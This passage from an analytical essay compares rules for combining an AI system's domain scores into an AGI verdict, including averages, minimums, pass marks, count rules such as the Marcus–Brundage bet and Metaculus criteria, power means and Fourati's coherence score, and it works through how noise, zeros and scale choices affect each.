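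*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) uses this formula to assess Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur gets 0.37 for generality because it lacks vision and a body. Generality makes up a quarter of the overall score. Another quarter measures how closely the model's performance matches people's, and the remaining half measures whether it has the mechanisms that cognitive theories describe.

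They write that high scores for generality and performance "should not compensate for the absence of the mechanisms", but in a weighted sum they do. Centaur scores only 0.17 for mechanisms, and about four-fifths of its total of 0.42 comes from the other two scores. A model with none of the mechanisms and full marks for everything else would get 0.5, more than Centaur.

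## The minimum, and pass marks in every domain or in most

Unlike a weighted average, the minimum gives a strong domain no way to offset a zero. For the ten domain scores s₁ to s₁₀,

Minimum = min(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀)

The all-domains rule is closely related to the minimum but gives a yes-or-no result instead of a score. A system counts as AGI only if it reaches the pass mark set for each domain. If the pass mark is the same in every domain, say 60, this is equivalent to requiring the system's minimum to be at least 60.

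The all-domains rule requires weaker assumptions about the scores than the minimum does, though. To take a minimum, an evaluator has to assume that scores are comparable across domains, so that 40% in visual processing is as bad as 40% in working memory. With pass marks, the evaluator only has to decide how much of each ability is enough, and can require 90% in one domain and 50% in another. If m₁ to m₁₀ are the pass marks, a system passes when the smallest of the margins s₁ − m₁, …, s₁₀ − m₁₀ is zero or more.

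Pass marks give a cruder result than the minimum does. If the pass mark is 60 in every domain, a system that scores 59 in one domain and 100 in the rest fails, and so does GPT-4, which scores 0 in four domains. The minimum gives the first system a score of 59 and GPT-4 a score of 0.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind's framework comes close to an all-domains rule but does not adopt one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell, Shane Legg and colleagues, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic faculties.

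Evaluators would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a large sample of people. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). The system's score in each faculty is the percentage of the sample it outperforms, so all ten faculties share a common scale.

The paper describes three of the many profiles a system might have:

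| Profile | What the paper infers |
|---|---|
| Below the human median in one or more faculties | Significant weaknesses; likely to struggle in at least some real-world situations |
| Above the median in all ten | Likely to perform well in many real-world situations |
| At the 99th percentile in all ten | Can match almost anyone in the sample on everything tested |

Burnell and colleagues don't publish a total score or say which of these profiles, if any, would be AGI. The choice would matter a lot, because the middle profile requires a slightly better than ordinary result in each faculty, which many people would miss in at least one, while the last requires an exceptional result in all of them. Even for the last profile, they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

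Even so, their reasoning is non-compensatory. They write that a system lagging behind humans in even one faculty would clearly fail to match the generality of human intelligence, and they don't suggest that strength in other faculties could make up for it. They are less sure what such a gap would mean in practice. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, for example, but say researchers still need to demonstrate the links between each faculty and real-world performance.

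The first profile also includes both a system at the 49th percentile in attention and the 99th in the other nine faculties, and a system that trails nearly everyone in all ten. Telling them apart requires looking at each system's full profile, which is what the paper mainly recommends.

Nobody could apply the framework in full when it came out. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When the company announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it added executive functions to the list and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of all five. Missing tests affect the rules differently. Under the all-domains rule, an evaluator with results for only five faculties can reject a system that fails one of them, but can't accept any system. The lowest of the five scores is only an upper limit on the true minimum. The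 evaluator can also publish an average of the five as if nothing were missing, which is convenient but risky.

### Legg's definitions

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper. Legg's later work doesn't consistently favor one way of combining abilities. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* quotes the definition that Legg and Marcus Hutter gave in 2007, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which need not include every environment. The mathematical version of that definition is compensatory because it adds up an agent's performance across environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

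In 2023 Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which, as Todd describes it, separates how many tasks a system can do from how well it can do each one. Treating generality as a number of tasks is closer to a count rule, under which a system must pass a stated number of domains or tasks and can fail the others. The 2026 framework, with Legg as its last author, presents ten separate results without combining them.

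### Progress that the minimum misses

Improvements outside the weakest domain don't change the minimum, so it is the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in the profiles from Hendrycks and colleagues.

When the weakest domain improves, the minimum can exaggerate the change in overall ability. For example, a system might score 90 in nine domains and 0 in memory storage until its developer, after three years of work on memory, finds a method that raises storage to 90 in one release. The minimum would stay at 0 for three years and then jump to 90, while the average would rise from 81 to 90. Someone following the minimum would conclude that the system had made no progress and then that it had gained all its abilities at once, when it had most of them all along. Before the jump, a forecaster would have had no trend to extrapolate.

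One fix is to break ties by the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on, an ordering economists call leximin. In ascending order, GPT-4's scores begin 0, 0, 0, 0 and GPT-5's begin 0, 30, 40, 40, so they tie on the minimum and GPT-5 ranks higher on the second-lowest score. Leximin is as strict as the minimum, because no gain elsewhere can make up for a lower worst score. But it only ranks systems and doesn't measure how much better GPT-5 is. It still puts a system that scores 1 in every domain ahead of one with nine perfect scores and a zero.

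### How noise lowers the minimum

Test scores contain errors, because a test uses only some of the possible questions and a model may answer the same question differently on another day. Averaging cancels many of these errors, but taking the minimum picks out the domain where the error happened to lower the score most.

Suppose a system's true score is 70 in all ten domains, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of the ten will be right on average, with a standard error of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. The minimum should also be 70, but the lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution falls about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The expected minimum is therefore

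70 − (1.54 × 5) ≈ 62.3

Repeating the whole exercise and averaging the results wouldn't help, because the average minimum would still be near 62. The gap grows with the number of domains. The expected minimum is about 64 with five domains and 61 with twenty, even though the system's true score is the same. The bias shrinks if the errors are correlated, and the expected minimum is about 64.6 at a correlation of 0.5 between any two domains.

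The bias varies with the profile. GPT-5's zero in memory storage is 30 points below its next-lowest score, so errors of a few points would hardly ever change which domain comes last, and the minimum would be about right. A system with several equally weak domains gets the full penalty. The minimum is supposed to favor even profiles, but this difference in bias can make it rank an uneven one first. A system that truly scores 63 in one domain and 90 in the other nine has an expected minimum of about 63, just above that of the system that truly scores 70 everywhere.

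The all-domains rule has the same problem in a different form. The table gives the chance that a system passes when the pass mark is 65 and the errors are as before:

| Rule | True score 65 in every domain | True score 70 | True score 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 65 | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| At least 65 in eight of ten domains | 5% | 80% | 99.9% |
| At least 65 in all ten domains | 0.1% | 18% | 79% |

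If the announced pass mark is 65 in every domain, a system with a true score of 70 in each would still fail the all-domains rule more than four times out of five. It would need a true score of about 78 in every domain to have a 95% chance of passing, so the effective pass mark is about 78.

Most of these errors are failures of systems that should have passed, which some evaluators may accept. A system that truly scores 50 in one domain and 90 in the rest has about a 0.1% chance of passing in all ten, but it is almost certain to pass if the rule uses the average or requires passes in eight of the ten. If the worry is letting a system with a serious gap work unsupervised, the all-domains rule rarely makes that mistake.

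Evaluators could halve the random errors by asking four times as many questions, which would raise the expected minimum in the first example to about 66. They could also retest the lowest-scoring domain and use only the new score, which would average 70 in that example. In other cases, retesting can overestimate the minimum, because bad luck on the first test may have given the lowest score to a domain that isn't the system's weakest.

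*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* asks evaluators to quantify the uncertainty in each faculty, which it attributes to the quality of the tasks, doubts about whether they measure the intended faculty, and the randomness of the models. In a footnote, the paper considers a stricter test than the 99th percentile, requiring a system to match the best person in the sample in every faculty, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The same problem applies to the lowest of a system's ten scores, since a minimum is also an extreme value.

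### Count rules

A count rule allows a fixed number of failures. If a system must pass eight of ten domains, the evaluator in effect ignores its two worst results and applies the all-domains rule to the others. The system passes when its third-lowest score reaches the pass mark.

That third-lowest score can also serve as a less strict version of the minimum. It is 0 for GPT-4 and 40 for GPT-5, so it shows some of the progress that the minimum doesn't. It is also less sensitive to noise, as the table above shows for eight out of ten. But the number of domains passed can change abruptly with the pass mark. GPT-5 passes eight domains if the mark is 40 and only five if it is 41, because it scores exactly 40 in working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing.

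Count rules are partly compensatory because a pass in one domain can replace a pass in another. If the rule requires eight passes out of ten, a system with no long-term memory storage can qualify by passing eight of the other nine domains. The compensation is limited, because an excellent result counts no more than a bare pass and nothing makes up for a third failure. Anyone who objects to the average because it allows one zero should object to the eight-out-of-ten rule for the same reason. Making some domains compulsory would answer the objection, but would start an argument about which ones.

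### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The best-known count rule for AGI comes from a bet that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. They describe four as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as being at the limits of what the most capable people can do, which matches the order of the list:

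| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new movie, including the plot twists and jokes; answer questions about a new novel, going beyond the literal text; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve its puzzles |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert |
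| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence but, according to the page, not necessarily Marcus's beliefs. Both agree that eight out of ten would be "strong evidence" for the G in AGI.

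The threshold of eight has some odd consequences. A system that could do all the ordinary and expert tasks would pass only six, so it would also need two of the four hardest, which most people could never do. A system could also be unable to follow a movie or a novel and still reach eight by doing all the other tasks, including writing great books and making great discoveries. Marcus and Brundage don't explain why they chose eight rather than seven or nine. In an earlier challenge to Elon Musk, Marcus (2022) required at least three of five benchmarks.

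The count rule is easier to defend as evidence of generality than as a definition of it, because the claim is more modest. Passing eight very different tasks would suggest that a system could do many others that nobody had tested. In people, the positive manifold (the tendency for those who do well on one cognitive test to do well on others) supports this inference. The inference is weaker for machines, particularly if developers know the list and can work on each task separately.

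The bet's rules partly prevent that. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, although some tailoring is allowed, on the grounds that people also need to study screenplays before writing a good one. The costs have to be modest, with a suggested limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges has broad discretion, including in assessing how general the successful systems are.

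The result could depend on how strictly judges apply the one-system requirement. If they credit each task to whichever system did it best, the count could reach eight even though no single system passed eight. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that what several systems can do between them isn't necessarily something any one of them can do. It cites OpenAI's account of its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. According to that account, an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalize and verify it.

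An AI can fail two whole tasks and still win the bet, but a later clarification set a stricter rule within the proofs task. The AI would be tested on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and would have to convert all 20 correctly, although only proofs that build on existing libraries of computer-checkable mathematics would be eligible. An AI that converted 97% of such proofs correctly would have about a 54% chance of passing, and one that converted 99% correctly would have an 82% chance.

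The bet is still running. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, a forecast listed in *2025 in AI predictions*. Early that year, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that estimate is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Marcus still uses the criteria, and AGI Society notes that they came up in a reply to Nvidia chief Jensen Huang's claim in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

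### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two long-running questions about AGI, one about a "weakly general" AI system and one about a "general" one. Each requires a single, unified system to pass four tests. This is an all-domains rule, with particular tests standing in for the domains.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* uses tests that a typical college-educated person should find easy. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires tasks that at least some people can do.

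| Type of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions to try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | 90% average on a large set of questions across many subjects |
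| Problem solving | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT | 90% of interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, on the first attempt |
| Action | Explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware |

The knowledge test in Metaculus's question on general AI once combined both kinds of rule, a pass mark in every subject and a required average. A copy of the question on Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. The version of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* saved in March 2026 requires only the average, so Metaculus appears to have dropped the minimum for each subject.

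The question set, MMLU, covers 57 subjects and gives four possible answers to each question, so guessing earns about 25%. If only the average counts, a system can guess at random in seven subjects and still reach 90% by being perfect in the other 50. The 75% floor ruled this out, though a system could still score 75% in as many as 22 subjects if it was perfect in the rest. A floor and an average together therefore allow a fair amount of unevenness but prevent a very low score in any subject. Without the floor, a high score in law can make up for a low one in medicine, but no score on the knowledge test can make up for failing to build the Ferrari.

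Both Metaculus questions were still open in a listing from the second half of 2026. The median forecast for weakly general AI was September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI, the median was November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The weakly general question shows how a single unmet criterion can delay a positive verdict. Its author, listed only as Anthony, opened it in January 2020. By February 14, 2026, according to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was saying that AI had met all the criteria except the classic Atari game, which dates from the 1980s. Models had long since mastered the SAT, another of the criteria.

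Specialized programs can play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agent57 beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games, including this one, but it trained on billions of frames, and 100 hours of play at 60 frames a second is only about 22 million frames. Agent57 also can't hold a conversation or take the SAT. Unlike the other three criteria, the game tests whether a system can learn to act in an unfamiliar place from limited experience, so the test's age is a poor reason to drop it. A better objection is that developers have little reason to run this exact test. The question may stay open because nobody has tried, so a "no" could mean either that a system failed or that none was tested.

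Mollick's count also assumes that a model has met the conversation test, which is debatable. The 2023 post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* judged this test the hardest of the four criteria, because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the machine fail. The Loebner Prize no longer runs. The criterion asks for a test of that type, so a new contest would do, but someone has to decide whether it is similar enough. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025.

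The general question can resolve even if one of its tests stalls. A demonstration has to meet all four criteria, but the question can also resolve if a system's developers state confidently and credibly that it could meet them, or if the question's author and two AI experts decide so by majority vote. Marcus and Brundage go further and tell their judges to ask whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, so that a system doesn't lose a point because nobody had a commercial reason to attempt the task. These rules replace a measurement with someone's opinion of how the system would have done. An evaluator with ten domain scores from a full set of tests wouldn't need that opinion, but would still have to choose the pass marks.

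## Averages that penalise uneven profiles

Power means fill the range between the average and the minimum. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p,

Power mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

A power mean raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1, this gives the ordinary average. With p = −1, the first step turns each score into its reciprocal (10 becomes 1/10), and the result is the harmonic mean. Low scores dominate the harmonic mean because their reciprocals are large. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because 1/p is undefined, but its results approach the geometric mean as p approaches 0, so mathematicians use the geometric mean there. As p falls without limit, the power mean approaches the lowest score.

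A system with scores of 10 and 90 has a power mean of 50 at p = 1, 40 at p = 0.5, 30 at p = 0, 18 at p = −1 and about 10.7 at p = −10. A system with two scores of 50 has a power mean of 50 at every exponent. The more uneven the profile, the further the power mean drops as p falls.

### What a better memory would add

GPT-5's zero in long-term memory storage makes its score depend heavily on the exponent. The table compares its published profile with an otherwise identical one in which storage rises to 30%. Fourati labels the improved system "GPT-6?", but it is unrelated to the model OpenAI later released under that name.

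| Rule | Storage at 0% | Storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 57 | 60 |
| Power mean at p = 0.5 | 49 | 57 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 15 | 54 |
| Power mean at p = −0.5 | 0 | 51 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 49 |
| Minimum | 0 | 30 |

Strictly, the geometric mean of a profile with a zero is zero. The table shows 15 because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and a different replacement would change the score.

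The change adds three points to the average, but about 39 to the geometric mean and 49 to the harmonic mean. Raising storage further, from 30% to 60%, would add another three points to the average but only about four to each of the other two means. It would not raise the minimum, because GPT-5 also scores 30% for speed.

### Fourati's coherence score

Anyone who reports a single power mean has to choose an exponent. Fourati avoids choosing one by averaging over many.

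The calculation starts with the ten domain scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with any zero replaced by one millionth. The next step is to work out the power mean for a series of evenly spaced exponents from −1 to 1. Plotted against the exponent, these values form a curve that is flat for an even profile and slopes down to the left for an uneven one. The coherence score is the average height of the curve, which is the area under it divided by 2, the width of the range. If M(p) is the power mean at exponent p, then

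Coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Fourati published these results, as percentages:

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| **Coherence score** | **7** | **24** |

The five points on each curve are enough to check the bottom row. For GPT-5, the midpoints between neighbouring values are 54, 33, 8 and 0, which average 23.75 and round to 24. The same steps give 7 for GPT-4. With the current domain scores, which average 57 instead of 58, GPT-5's coherence score is about 23.

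Nearly all of that 23 comes from exponents above 0, because the zero in memory storage keeps the left half of the curve near zero. Raising storage to 30% would lift the left half to around 50 and the coherence score from 23 to 54. The same 30-point gain in auditory processing, from 60% to 90%, would raise the coherence score by only about one point.

When no domain is close to zero, the coherence score, which averages over exponents, differs little from the geometric mean. With storage at 30%, both are 54 for GPT-5. A system that scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth has a coherence score of 70 and a geometric mean of 72. In cases like these an evaluator might as well use the geometric mean, which is easier to calculate and explain. Fourati calls the geometric mean a "sweet spot" between sensitivity to progress and strictness about weak domains.

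Fourati considers even 24% an upper bound for GPT-5, because the domain scores are themselves averages of narrower scores. For example, combining the parts of on-the-spot reasoning with a weighted geometric mean lowers GPT-5's score in that domain from 70% to 19%.

### Where the ranking flips

The system with nine perfect domains and a zero beats the system with 60 in every domain on the average and loses on the minimum, so at some exponent in between they must tie. For any p above 0, the uneven system's power mean is

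100 × 0.9^(1/p)

The uneven system scores 90 at p = 1, 81 at p = 0.5, 59 at p = 0.2, 35 at p = 0.1, and zero at p = 0 and below. The even system scores 60 at every p. The two tie at p ≈ 0.21, and the uneven system scores higher only when p is above that.

The coherence score covers exponents on both sides of the tie. It gives the even system 60 and the uneven system about 36 if the zero is exact, or 38 with Fourati's small replacement for zero. By this measure, a system that matches an educated adult in nine domains out of ten is about as general as one that gets little more than a third of the points in every domain. Someone who needs an assistant that can remember last week's instructions might accept that comparison. A mathematician who wants help with one self-contained proof would find it absurd, but may not need a measure of generality at all.

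Nine perfect domains and one zero is the best possible profile containing a zero, so a coherence score above 38 guarantees that no domain scores zero. The average guarantees this only above 90. But the coherence score penalises a score just above zero much less than it penalises a zero. If the uneven system scored 2% in its weakest domain, its coherence score would be about 61, higher than that of the system with 60 in every domain. Few people would say that having 2% of an adult's memory, rather than none, makes a system that much more general.

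### The range of exponents and their weights

A measure designed to penalise uneven profiles should stop at p = 1, because power means with higher exponents reward unevenness. At p = 2, for example, the system with nine perfect domains and a zero gets 95, more than its average of 90.

The lower limit of −1 is harder to justify. Fourati notes that the harmonic mean (p = −1) already misses nearly as much progress as the minimum does, and that even p = −0.5 imposes a heavy penalty. These are reasons not to go far below 0, but they support stopping at −0.5 or 0 at least as well as stopping at −1.

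The choice of range affects the ranking. Averaged over exponents from 0 to 1, the system with nine perfect domains and an exact zero gets 71, ahead of the system with 60 everywhere. Its score falls to 36 over −1 to 1 and to 18 over −3 to 1. The uneven system ranks higher only if the range starts above about −0.19. Fourati's method therefore replaces the choice of one exponent with the choice of a range, which a reader can dispute for the same reasons.

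Giving every exponent the same weight is also a choice, because p is only one way to measure how much a rule lets domains compensate for each other. The trade-off rate is another, and for a system with scores of 10 and 90 it rises from 1 at p = 1 to 9 at p = 0 and 81 at p = −1. If equal steps in that rate had equal weight, nine-tenths of the weight would fall on exponents below 0, compared with half under Fourati's method. The system with nine perfect domains and an exact zero in the tenth could then score no more than 9.

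Every exponent from −1 to 0 gives a total of zero to any system with a zero in one domain. Because nobody knows the right exponent, an evaluator might weight them all equally, treating each as equally plausible. But this in effect gives even odds to the view that a single missing ability leaves a system with no general intelligence at all. Those odds need a justification other than the range being symmetrical around 0.

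Fourati describes strict rules such as the harmonic mean as "excessively punitive" and says that lenient ones, including the average, exaggerate progress. Averaging scores that are too low with scores that are too high gives a score in between, but evidence from outside the formula is needed to show whether that score is right.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

Fourati cites results from two outside benchmarks as support for the coherence score as a measure of general ability. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a system has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5, solved about 18% of them, and GPT-5 on its "High" setting solved about 10%. Both figures are closer to GPT-5's coherence score of 24 than to its average of 58. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, which is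 close to its coherence score of 7 and far from its average of 27.

This is weak evidence, mainly because the percentages measure different things. The share of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, so an easier set would have given GPT-5 a higher score without changing its abilities. Most scores between 0 and 100 will also be close to a model's result on some benchmark. GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, scores from 1% to 94% across the benchmarks in Fourati's appendix.

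The comparison also uses only two models, with a different benchmark for each. For GPT-5, the geometric mean (16) does better than the coherence score (24), because it falls between the two ARC-AGI-2 results while the coherence score is above both.

GPT-5's coherence score is low mainly because the model can't store long-term memories, and ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test that ability either. According to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, the first two versions of ARC-AGI measured "passive fluid intelligence". That corresponds most closely to on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 scored 70%. A model can solve a self-contained puzzle without remembering anything from last week, so if the two scores agree, it isn't because both measure the same weakness.

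ARC-AGI-2 scores have since risen sharply. In December 2025 the best result that ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model was 37.6%, by Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. If ARC-AGI-2 scores tracked coherence scores, these models would now have coherence scores of around 95, which would require at least about 60% in every domain. A benchmark of visual puzzles can't establish whether they are that well rounded.

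GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC Prize's newer ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore simple games and work out their rules and goals without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games are narrow and closed-ended compared with the real world. Astra's score depended on the software around it. At the highest reasoning setting, it got 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. Since the same model's score can vary this much on the same games, a rough match between a benchmark and an AGI formula doesn't mean much.

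A more informative test would use many models and compare rankings instead of raw percentages. Researchers could measure all ten domains for each model, then check which exponent best predicts how the models rank on long tasks that need several abilities at once. That would give them an empirical reason to prefer some exponents to others.

### Showing the whole curve

Fourati accepts that no single number can capture intelligence and treats the power means as complementary. The average reflects breadth, the geometric mean reflects balance, and the coherence score summarises how well the result holds up as the rule becomes stricter. Fourati recommends that developers report the average together with a measure such as the coherence score. Fourati also plots the full curve of power means for each model, which should become higher and flatter with progress toward AGI.

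Publishing the curve addresses most of the objections about range and weights, because readers can look up whichever exponent they find reasonable. They can also see whether the exponent affects a particular comparison. The curves of the uneven system and the system that scores 60 everywhere cross, so any ranking of those two depends on a judgment about how much strength in one ability should offset weakness in another.

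But a curve doesn't show which domain is weak. GPT-5's curve would look the same if its zero were in mathematics and its 100 in memory storage, although such a system would be useful for very different things. The list of ten domain scores contains everything in the curve and also shows where the weakness is. The curve is best used to supplement this profile when comparing systems.

### Measuring generality separately

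The coherence score combines how able a system is with how evenly its abilities are distributed. A score of 54 could belong to a system with 54 in every domain, or to GPT-5 if it had a modest memory. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) reports capability and generality as separate numbers.

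Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define generality differently. They argue that it can be misleading to judge generality by how much a system's scores vary between domains, as most people would. In their example, two agents each average 62.5% over six tasks of four questions each. The first gets some credit on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. But sorting the questions by subject instead of by task shows that the first agent fails every question in one subject, even the easy ones. The second consistently does well on the easy questions in every subject and mostly fails the hard ones, so they consider it more general.

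On their definition, a fully general agent can do every task up to some level of difficulty. The calculation needs a difficulty rating, h, for each task and the agent's success rate at each difficulty, ψ(h). Capability is the area under the graph of success against difficulty:

Capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A quantity called spread measures how far the graph departs from a single step, with complete success up to some difficulty and complete failure beyond it:

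Spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

Generality is 1 divided by the spread. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5, a spread of 0 and therefore infinite generality. An agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty also has a capability of 5, but its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2. To make different tests easier to compare, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalized version that runs from −1 to 1 and gives the first agent 1 and the second 0.

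This approach scores capability and generality separately for the two systems from the ranking flip. Suppose all ten domains have equally many tasks at each difficulty. The system with nine perfect domains and a zero solves 90% of the tasks at every level, so its capability is 9 and its normalized generality is 0. If the system with 60 in every domain solves everything up to difficulty 6, its capability is 6 and its normalized generality is 1. The uneven system is more capable and the even one is more general, and nobody has to decide how to trade one off against the other.

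A score of 60 in every domain could also come from a system that solves a random 60% of tasks at every difficulty. That system's normalized generality would be 0, the same as the uneven system's, and its spread would be larger (4.9 compared with 3). Domain scores alone can't distinguish a dependable system with limited abilities from an erratic one. The table from Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't include success rates by difficulty, so this kind of generality can't be calculated for GPT-5 from its ten scores.

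The correlation between capability and normalized generality varied widely between tests. It was only 0.03 among 496 people who solved mazes, and 0.36 among 48 people who continued series of letters. Two simple computer programs did very well on the letter series overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series and failed easy ones that followed a different kind of pattern. In an object-recognition test with people, monkeys and neural networks, the correlation was 0.92, although Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think the design of the test may have caused that.

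Each of these experiments used one kind of task, so they show that the measure can detect uneven performance within a domain but don't test it across ten. The results also depend on how researchers rate difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for identifying species of iris, a type of decision tree was the most general under one measure of difficulty and a support vector machine was the most general under another. Rating difficulty across domains would be harder still, because researchers would have to decide, for example, which calculus problem is as difficult as remembering a grocery list for a week.

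## Zeros, scales and the division of abilities into domains

The rules described so far all start from a list of domain scores. Producing that list means deciding what counts as zero, how much ability a point represents, and where one domain stops and the next begins. These decisions affect the average, but they matter more under strict rules, because one low score can determine the whole result.

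### What a zero can mean

A zero can mean that a system lacks an ability altogether. GPT-5's zero in long-term memory storage is probably of this kind, since the model scored zero on all three parts and its parameters don't change when a user tells it something.

A zero can also mean that a system has some of the ability, but not enough to earn a point. Hendrycks and colleagues report scores in whole points, and a few abilities are worth only one. GPT-5 got 0 out of 1 for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. A model that found the rule a third of the time might score zero, the same as one that never found it.

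Sometimes a zero only means that the system couldn't take the test. In 2023 GPT-4 could neither accept nor produce sound, so it was bound to score zero in auditory processing. If a similar system scores 80 in each of the other nine domains, counting the zero gives an average of 72 and a minimum of 0, while leaving out auditory processing gives 80 for both. According to Aguilera Briones, CHC theory leaves some choices to whoever applies it to machines, including how to treat missing modalities such as sound.

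### Replacing a zero with a small number

Fourati suggests thinking of the tiny number that replaces a zero, or floor, as the smallest competence a test can detect. The size of the floor has a large effect on the geometric mean, as these calculations from the published profiles show:

| Floor | GPT-5's average | GPT-5's geometric mean | GPT-4's geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.1 | 39 | 9 |
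| 0.1% | 57.0 | 31 | 4 |
| 0.0001% | 57.0 | 15 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001% | 57.0 | 10 | 0.04 |

Each tenfold reduction in the floor lowers GPT-5's geometric mean by about 21%, because one of its ten scores is zero and 10^(−1/10) is about 0.79. The same reduction lowers GPT-4's geometric mean by about 60%, because four of its scores are zero. The ratio of GPT-5's geometric mean to GPT-4's therefore grows from about 4 with the highest floor in the table to about 260 with the lowest.

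No practical test could tell these floors apart. A system that can answer 1% of memory questions has a 37% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. A floor of 0.0001% means one right answer in a million.

Fourati's paper is also inconsistent about the floor. The main text defines scores from 0 to 100 and sets the floor at one millionth (the last row of the table). The appendix divides the scores by 100 before applying the same floor (the row above). The appendix's method reproduces the published geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, which is based on the earlier total of 58, but the main text's method gives 10.

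The coherence score is also sensitive to the floor. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's score would be about 36 instead of 23.

A very low floor also makes the first trace of an ability add a lot to the score. With the floor at 0.0001%, raising GPT-5's memory storage from zero to 1% adds 23 points to its geometric mean, while raising it from 1% to 30% adds only another 16. A developer could therefore gain more by getting a model to remember one item in a hundred than by improving that to a modest but usable memory for past events.

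### Moving or stretching a scale

Suppose an uneven system scores 20 in memory and 80 in mathematics, while an even one scores 45 in both. The evaluator then changes one of the tests but neither of the systems. Adding easy questions to the memory test might raise both memory scores by 30 points. A harder mathematics test might cut both mathematics scores to 40% of what they were.

| Rule | Original tests (uneven, even) | Easier memory test | Harder mathematics test |
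|---|---|---|---|
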